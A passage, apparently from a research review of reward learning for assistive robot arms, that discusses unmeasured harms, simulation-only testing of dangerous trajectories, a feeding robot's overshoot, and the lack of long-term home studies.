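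The studies also did not count spills, collisions or near misses. Measuring harm directly is difficult because a robot that is still learning may propose dangerous trajectories. For this reason, Merker and colleagues showed their robot's trajectories only in simulation. They considered filtering out the dangerous ones so that a real arm could perform the rest, but cited research that found that rewards learned only from acceptable behaviour rate bad behaviour too highly. The feeding robot that moved the spoon behind the person's head had a similar problem, since its training data contained few examples of going too far.

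None of these studies followed people who went on using the robot at home or at work, where people move the furniture, may share one robot arm, and may want different things on different days. It is therefore an open question whether a reward learned from ten or fifteen answers would still suit the user after a month, and how often the user would have to correct it.
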